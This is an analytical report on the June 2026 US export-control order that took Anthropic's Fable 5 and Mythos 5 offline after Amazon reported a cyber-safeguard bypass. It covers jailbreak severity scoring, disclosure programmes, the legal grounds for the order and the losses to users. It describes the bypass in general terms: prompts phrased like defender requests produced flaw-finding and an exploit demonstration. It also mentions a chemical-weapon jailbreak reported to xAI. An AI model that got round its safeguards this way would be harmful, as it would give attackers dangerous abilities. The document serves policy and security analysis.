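- from Anthropic: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
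- from OpenAI: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- from Moonshot: Kimi K2.7

All eight models succeeded, which is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was easy. Haiku 4.5's success is the most informative because it is a small, cheap model. It should have failed if the demonstration had relied on Mythos 5's standout ability to exploit flaws.

The comparison with weaker models is less convincing as evidence that the bypass was harmless. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That seems right for the tasks in the report, but Anthropic did not describe trying the technique on flaws that the weaker models miss. It also did not publish success rates or how much help each model got. A model that finds a flaw on the first attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that needs fifty attempts and an expert to sort through the results.

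### What outsiders concluded

Moussouris concluded that the behaviour was not a bypass. She thought the prompts worked because they were requests that defenders need to make, and that a model that refused them would be worse at repairing software. She has helped write the international standards on disclosing flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her, so she was not neutral, and her conclusion was easier to dismiss than one from a reviewer both sides had picked. An unnamed official objected to her for a different reason, calling her a "radical Democrat", according to Kahn. That has no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly.

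The open letter Stamos organised, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", went to Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 14 June, SC Media reported. Its signatories, who included people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been doing both at superhuman levels since the previous year. They named GPT-5.5, recent Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi among the models that could do the kind of review Amazon had got from Fable 5.

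The letter is better evidence about what defenders need than about the bypass. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed it without reading Amazon's paper. Stamos was more careful in his interview with Hendrix. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, and much better than others at writing working exploits. He wanted the government to enforce written rules against only one ability, creating complete exploit chains, because finding single bugs had become easy everywhere. By that standard, nothing in the accounts of Amazon's report would have justified a shutdown.

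CAISI is the only US government body whose technical view has become public, and only in Anthropic's paraphrase. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* presents "extraordinarily strong" as CAISI's own description, which goes a little further than Anthropic did. The view concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it does not settle how serious this bypass was. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if its researchers did think the original safeguards were that strong, they could have told Lutnick so before he signed the letter.

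In an independent test in July, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but less than $300 was enough to defeat those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the result doesn't show how the June version would have done.

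### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Anthropic may have started work on a fix early, since Stamos believed by 16 June that it had already made small changes to the classifier.

The fix also interrupts harmless coding work more often, and Anthropic has not published how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in July she complained that the restored model was still slowing them down. She had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Whether she was right depends on what counts as a meaningful fix. Anthropic blocked this technique, but the 99% figure does not show whether it also blocked reworded versions.

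The fix is also a bit odd on Anthropic's own account. A user who tries the reported technique now gets sent to Opus 4.8, which will probably produce the same results, since Anthropic's tests found that it can identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For flaws like those in the report, then, the new classifier adds inconvenience and almost no security. It helps only with flaws that Fable 5 would find and Opus 4.8 would miss. Such flaws exist, since Mythos 5 could crash a larger number of fully patched programs than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests. So the classifier makes sense as a safety measure if the officials' worry was at least partly right, but if Anthropic was entirely right, it was mainly a concession to get the model back.

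### Scoring the finding

In June, developers and governments had no common scale for saying how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one along with the model's return, and Anthropic published a fuller draft in early July, dated by Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, to the first days after the relaunch. Amazon, Microsoft and Google worked on it too. The draft has four criteria:

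1. **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for help that significantly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences. The score falls if the attacker needs expert judgement to pick the good answers out of the bad ones.
2. **Breadth**: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
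3. **Ease of weaponisation**: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
4. **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is public, or obvious enough that it might as well be, gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

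The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the sum understates the risk, but may not lower it.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before that date would have been serious, because nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

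For Amazon's finding, the criteria give roughly these scores. They are in words because the evidence is too coarse for numbers.

| Criterion | Score | Reason | Whose account it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Anthropic's tests; the open letter makes a similar claim |
| Breadth | Low | Several flaws, but a single exploit demonstration and no complete attack | Anthropic, and Moussouris, who reviewed the paper at its request |
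| Ease of weaponisation | Medium | The prompting took little skill, but people did several steps by hand | Mainly Moussouris; Anthropic also called the technique simple |
| Discoverability | High | The prompts resembled everyday requests, and the press had described them within three days | Public reporting, so not dependent on Anthropic |

The capability gain in the first row is zero, which makes the finding CJS-0 regardless of its high discoverability. If the administration was right that the bypass unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, capability gain and breadth would both be high. Combined with an easy and widely known technique, they would put the finding at or near the top of the scale. Anthropic and the administration could therefore have used the same scale in June and ended up at opposite ends of it. The scale would still have helped, because testers can check whether a technique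 works on flaws that other models miss, which is easier to resolve than a dispute over whether a jailbreak is "narrow".

The stopping rule has a drawback because capability gain is measured relative to other models, some of which have weak safeguards. If an attacker can jailbreak a competitor's model of similar ability for $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little and scores low. Every developer could then rate its own jailbreaks as minor because its competitors' models are just as easy to misuse, and the total risk would keep rising.

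One ground for raising a finding's level is that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon because it exploits a basic ability of the model. Moussouris said this about Amazon's finding as a reason to leave the model alone, but an official could use her argument to score the finding higher.

### The framework and the reporting programme since July

The framework has moved from Anthropic to an industry body. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria. It is modeled on CVSS, the standard scale that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. A government that wanted to use the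 ratings would still have to decide which level justifies a recall.

Anthropic opened its reporting programme at the relaunch on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) described the programme's terms in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anyone may submit a hacking-related jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for reports.

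These are better terms than Anthropic offers for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. That programme pays, but researchers have to be accepted first, and they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect outside pressure explains the difference, since hacking was what got Fable 5 shut down. Gleave runs FAR.AI and has an interest in better access for testers, but the two sets of terms are easy to compare directly.

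Researchers may have no useful way to report jailbreaks to some other developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A developer may have a legal reason to ignore such an email, because a record that it knew about a danger could help someone sue it later.

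### Telling the developer first or the government first

In ordinary software security, the researcher tells the developer first because only the developer can write the patch. The same is true of a hosted model, but the fix can come much sooner. A software maker has to get its patch onto millions of machines, which is why Anthropic gives maintainers up to 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic can protect every user at once by changing a classifier on its own servers, so an embargo on a jailbreak could last days or a few weeks. In June, Anthropic had at most about two days, which is short even for a hosted model.

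Reporting a bypass only to the developer is a problem because the developer then judges how serious its own failure is. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to his testers but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. Anthropic's first reaction to Amazon's report fits that pattern, whether or not Anthropic was right about the severity. A developer may also not know that an intelligence agency has seen someone using the technique.

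A government can learn of such a weakness and warn other developers who share it. But in June the report went to people who could order a shutdown before it went to anyone whose job was to test it. Jassy told Bessent, and the cabinet-level decision came about a day later. The government had no set procedure for such a report. It had also given up one way to gain experience in handling them when President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. That order included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect safety test results for powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

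Going to the government first also affects who reports next time. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. It could also discourage testers. An engineer at Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". A cloud company may share its next report only with the developer if it expects the government to respond by shutting off a product its own customers use.

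Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report it receives and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a short embargo. It would resemble CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws between companies since 1988. Parts of such a system already exist. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The White House launched a federal clearinghouse the same month, and Anthropic had promised to take part. Axios had expected it to sort jailbreak reports, but Moussouris describes its work as coordinating scans, checking findings and setting priorities for repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

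For a case like Amazon's, the clearinghouse would need testers with access to the model and the authority to request a temporary block on the reported technique while they work. The testers could try the technique the same day on weaker models, and on planted flaws that those models miss. If only Fable 5 found the harder flaws, officials would have good reason to consider a suspension, and Anthropic would have the evidence in writing.

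## The order of 12 June 2026 and how it was lifted

In June the administration had no such procedure, so it used export-control law, which normally keeps sensitive American technology away from hostile states. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, and the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until July.

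### From the letter to the relaunch

All times are Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and, by its account, give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
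| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Anthropic's senior technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The talks evidently continued, because Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* later described them as intense and daily.

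A few websites date the models' return to about 18 June, but Anthropic's own record contradicts this, and on the evening of 18 June Herrera and Nolan still called it a mystery how the models would come back. The mistake may come from that day's news: Politico had reported that a deal was in the works, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul said he was very confident that the models would return within days.

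On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Everyone else still needed a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Mythos 5 came back more gradually than Fable 5. At the relaunch only a set of US organisations had it, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners.

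### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals and did not forbid Americans to use the models. Under the export rules, foreign nationals are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. The order covered them wherever they were, including in Anthropic's offices. Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

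Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that customers sign up with an email address, are not asked their nationality, and can easily disguise their location with a commercial VPN. Knowing their location would not have been enough anyway, because the order also covered a German engineer working in San Francisco.

Business customers made a partial ban even harder. When a company had connected Fable 5 to its own software, Anthropic received requests from that software and could not see which employee or contractor was behind them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that such indirect use by foreign staff could also count as an export. With more time, Anthropic might have managed a partial ban for Mythos 5, whose few users it had already vetted,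 but it could not have done so in one evening for Fable 5, which was open to the public.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 shut off for Americans too, and used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. The order of events supports this, since officials had spent Friday morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether and turned to a rule about foreigners when that failed. They probably wanted a full recall all along, but Lutnick had to justify it as an export control.

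### The legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve a foreign military. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check whether their product is on it.

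An is-informed letter is quicker. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, and the requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). No earlier letter had been nearly as broad as the one to Anthropic.

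Lutnick also relied on the deemed export rule, under which an American laboratory that shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Ohio is treated as exporting it to China. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that he and his colleagues had generally left deemed exports out of their controls on emerging technology because they worried about the effect on business in the United States.

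Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two grounds that Lutnick cited:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act.** Commerce may place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that an export needs a licence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
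- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations.** BIS may require a licence for a particular export if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up serving military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries, among them Iran and North Korea.

Under the military-intelligence rule, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials start from a presumption that they will refuse any licence. On paper, that presumption would have applied equally to a Canadian hospital that wanted Fable 5 and to a Russian spy agency.

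To uphold the order, a court would have to accept four things:

1. The models are technology that the export rules cover.
2. Letting somebody use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.
3. At least one of Lutnick's grounds fits the facts.
4. That ground allows a licence requirement for all foreigners, including those from friendly countries.

It is uncertain whether the rules cover the models at all. The regulations define technology as information that people need to develop, produce or use another item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), says that a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, best fit this definition. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have affected only some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick named the models themselves and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify the controlled items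 they help people make or use. The Biden administration had put weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in 2025.

### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Most of the legal argument was about whether Anthropic exports anything when somebody abroad types a question and gets an answer. BIS had dealt with similar questions in three advisory opinions to companies.

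In the first opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) decided that renting out computing power over the internet falls outside the rules, because the firm ships nothing to its customers. The firm therefore need not ask about their nationality. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS added in 2011 that a cloud company may let a foreign national maintain its servers without exporting the customers' data to that person, though access to other controlled software or technology could still need a licence. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS decided that no software is exported when foreign customers run a program on an American server and never download it. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website at the end of June.

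The rules on deemed exports seem to favour Anthropic too. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 statement by BIS that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

Congress was already trying to close the gap. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to American technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is decent evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

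The government's best argument is that some of the models' answers may themselves be controlled technology, as Rozenshtein suggests. If Mythos 5 writes working exploit code for a user abroad, Anthropic has sent that user new technical information, and the rules cover information that people need to develop or use controlled hacking tools. The older BIS opinions do not rule this out. In 2009 BIS was considering customers who ran their own programs on rented machines, where the provider could not see what they were doing, whereas Anthropic supplies the model that works out the answer. In 2014 BIS noted that there "may be export of technology" even when no software is exported.

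Commerce could also argue that access lets foreign laboratories distil the model, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. *Harvard Law Review* finds the argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

The argument about dangerous answers is stronger, but it covers only a small part of what Lutnick restricted. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking, and the model has filters to stop those that do. Rozenshtein concludes that the government could defend a blanket ban only as a precaution, by showing that the filters were not good enough. That depends on how serious Amazon's bypass was, which is disputed. The argument is stronger for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had lifted some of its hacking safeguards, though only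 for vetted users.

The regulations exempt software already in wide public circulation, which might have given Anthropic a way to avoid the order, according to *Harvard Law Review*. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, as the government contends, then Anthropic had arguably put it into wide circulation before the letter arrived.

Anthropic might still have lost in court. Months before the dispute, Cremean (2026) argued that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports. Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the practical case for such deference, which is that if officials conclude that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the conservative move is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, however, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very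 shaky legal ground", partly because earlier courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers sued on 23 June.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off.

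He seems to be right about the military-intelligence rule, which allows BIS to notify a company and does not mention other departments. The emerging-technology section fits his view less well. The statute's opening, as printed by GovInfo, has the President lead a process in which Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies essential to national security. FindLaw's copy of the later passages shows that this process includes a public comment period, and that Commerce's controls apply to the technologies identified through it. An interim control lets Commerce act before it publishes a regulation, but does not obviously let it skip identifying the technology. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick about this on 18 June in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

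Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is awkward because the only CAISI view on record, which Anthropic paraphrased, is that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this capable, but nobody outside the government can judge whether these were without seeing the evaluation.

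The Treasury secretary and the national cyber director joined Lutnick in Friday's decisions, and the National Security Agency had wanted export controls even before Fable 5 came out. But a formal review would still have made officials write down what they feared and why a narrower order would not be enough. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all of them. When another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models.

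### A fear of foreign spies and a ban on all foreigners

Lutnick wrote that he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

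Anthropic was already blocking access from hostile countries, so the people who newly lost access under the order were mostly harmless. McGuire complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let China get the chips used to make such models. The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a control of this kind could keep out some of the people the company needed to fix the problem. R Street observes that the order would not have stopped an American from using Fable 5 and passing the answers to a foreigner.

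The order's breadth has a reasonable defence. A Russian agency could use a front company in Canada or a stolen German account, and exempting allies would leave that route open. When the maker of a public product cannot tell who its users are, a ban on hostile countries alone might achieve very little.

But this defence does not explain why Mythos 5 had to be withdrawn. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards makes no difference to vetted Mythos 5 users, who already have a model with fewer safeguards. Officials were worried about a South Korean telecommunications firm among those users, and may have suspected that one of the users was leaking access. If so, they could have asked for only that user to be removed, as the government had already done with a telecommunications company.

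Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows how the original order might have been better targeted. It let named organisations use Mythos 5 to defend their systems, and it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Neither exemption required new technology. If Lutnick had included both on 12 June, he could have withdrawn Fable 5 from the public while letting the defenders he trusted most keep Mythos 5, their best tool.

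### Security alarm or punishment

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The administration and Anthropic had fallen out early in 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. The label kept Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

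Anthropic challenged the label in court. Some legal commentators had predicted in March that the courts would strike it down immediately, but Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) noted on 15 June that the label was still in force and the case was continuing. The article therefore cautioned against predicting that judges would reject the export order, since they give the government leeway on national security. Rozenshtein thought the label was legally dubious but the export order was at least plausible on its face.

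Several facts fit the theory that the order was punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. In October 2025, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, reports that in the spring Sacks also called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. If Sacks was right, it is hard to see why only Anthropic's models needed an export licence. The order came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, while other sources said only that officials had not objected.

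Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, Tom's Hardware reported, and some evidence supports him. Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, raised the alarm. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That is hard to explain if the only motive was to hurt Anthropic, although a request before a release is much milder than an order to shut down. The reported terms for lifting the controls also included no concession on weapons or surveillance.

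Ball's mixed explanation seems the most likely. He says officials had to make a technical judgement quickly, and with little technical background, about a company they were already prejudiced against. He also blames Anthropic for launching such a powerful model during a political fight without getting explicit approval. On this view, officials were genuinely alarmed, but hostility affected how they responded, and they had little inclination to believe Anthropic when it said that weaker models could do the same things. McGuire accepted that the security problem was real but wondered whether OpenAI or Google would ever have been treated the same way.

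### What Anthropic promised

For most of June, it was unclear what had to happen before the models could return. Sacks said that Anthropic had to fix the bypass. According to press accounts summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. An official quoted by Transformer said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could patch one bypass fairly quickly, but it could probably never promise that there would be no others, and it had no control over how fast the government secured its own computers. On 18 June, the four House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use and who would decide.

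Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave only a general answer. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes the three things he said Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- inform the government of any malicious activity

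Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

Anthropic's list, published the same day, is more specific. The company said that when a new model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, it would give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It would also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and had already been working with government testers for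 nearly two years.

The administration presented the outcome as a success. After the partial approval, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked over two weeks to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Anthropic did build a new classifier under this pressure, and it set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. The early access for government testers could matter more than either. If officials had tested the safeguards before 9 June, they could have judged Amazon's report much better by comparing it with their own results. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that there now seemed to be a process for setting standards for American models.

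Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that Commerce had "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols, and that a frontier model now counts as secure "when the government says so". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warned that the terms deserved scrutiny even though the immediate crisis was over.

Both readings are partly right. The pressure produced some useful safety work, but much of it could probably have been done without switching anything off. Anthropic had already invited government testers in, and in its first statement on the order it supported a power to block unsafe models under a clear statutory process. The threat of an order might have been enough to get the classifier and the extra testing, though officials could reply that they had asked on Friday morning and Anthropic had refused.

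The weakest part of the settlement is that none of the reported terms sets a level the safeguards must reach. Without one, Anthropic cannot prove it has kept its side, and Commerce cannot show that Fable 5 was too dangerous on 12 June but safe enough on 30 June. The next decision to switch off a model could also rest on private judgement. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that it strengthened the case for Europe to secure its own AI.

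## What users lost while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Other users complained, but few described their losses in writing as specifically as Legion did.

### Legion's lawsuit

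Legion is a US company in San Jose, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), although *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) called it Canadian. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, so the order applied to them directly. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its product.

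Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond what three laws allow: the Export Control Reform Act; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign commerce in an emergency; and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion named Lutnick among the defendants, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. Asked about the suit, Anthropic, which was not a party, said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

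Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It had good reason to use strong words, because a court grants a preliminary injunction, which Legion wanted, only to a plaintiff who is likely to suffer irreparable harm. The claim that the harm was existential is hard to believe, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Legion must have built most of its product with earlier models, which stayed available. Every rival also lost Fable 5 on the same evening, which weakens Legion's claim that it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing. Legion might have been worse off if Anthropic had managed to enforce the order as written, because competitors with only American staff would have kept the model.

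The claim is believable if it means only that Legion's developers had just moved their work to a new model, had to move it back overnight, and could not tell customers or investors how long the outage would last.

The government had not responded by 24 June, and there seem to be no reports of an answer or a ruling since. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so an injunction would no longer have any effect. Legion could still argue that the case matters because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

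### Security teams

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies with Mythos were using it to find flaws, try out new ways of defending their systems and learn what such models can do. She thought defenders had a limited time to prepare before attackers learned to use frontier AI fully, and that the shutdown used up some of that time. Stamos told Hendrix that defenders also need these models to automate detecting and responding to attacks, and that Fable 5 had looked very good for this, though after three days that could only have been a first impression.

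By Anthropic's figures, Glasswing partners found about 1,500 serious flaws a week in the spring. At that pace, two weeks without the model would have delayed about 3,000 discoveries, though nobody has published an actual count.

This number probably overstates the damage. Many open-source maintainers were so far behind on patching that they still had plenty of flaws to fix in June. The delay mattered more to companies checking their own code, because they can fix a flaw soon after finding it.

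How much partners lost also depends on whether they could go back to Mythos Preview, the April model. Anthropic said access to all its other models would continue, but did not name Mythos Preview. Partners who still had it would have lost fairly little of what they needed for repairs, since it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

Gloster also warned that a rule about nationality would split security teams, which tend to employ people from many countries, and push some of them into workarounds that nobody monitors. The split mostly didn't happen, because at first nobody had the models, and the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June gave foreign employees access too.

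None of the security executives who complained in these reports named an attack that the missing models would have stopped. That is weak evidence that defenders were safe without them, since a company may take months to discover a break-in and longer to admit it. Still, the claim that defenders suffered is based on expert opinion and what the models could do, not on a documented incident.

### The UK AI Security Institute

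The order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which The Next Web reported was evaluating the models at the time. The institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Few people outside the institute depended on this access, but cutting it off was probably the most self-defeating part of the shutdown. American officials badly needed to know how far a determined attacker could get with Fable 5, and their order locked out a friendly government's team that had already got partway through the model's safeguards. The amount of testing the institute lost is not public. It may have been only a couple of weeks' work, and CAISI could continue its own testing.

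The institute has since lost access again. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the model's 1 September launch, although similar American organisations got access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relied on the Financial Times. The British government replied that the institute still works closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Nobody has shown that the June order led to Anthropic's decision.

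### Allied governments

*Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos through Project Glasswing. The order made no exception for them.

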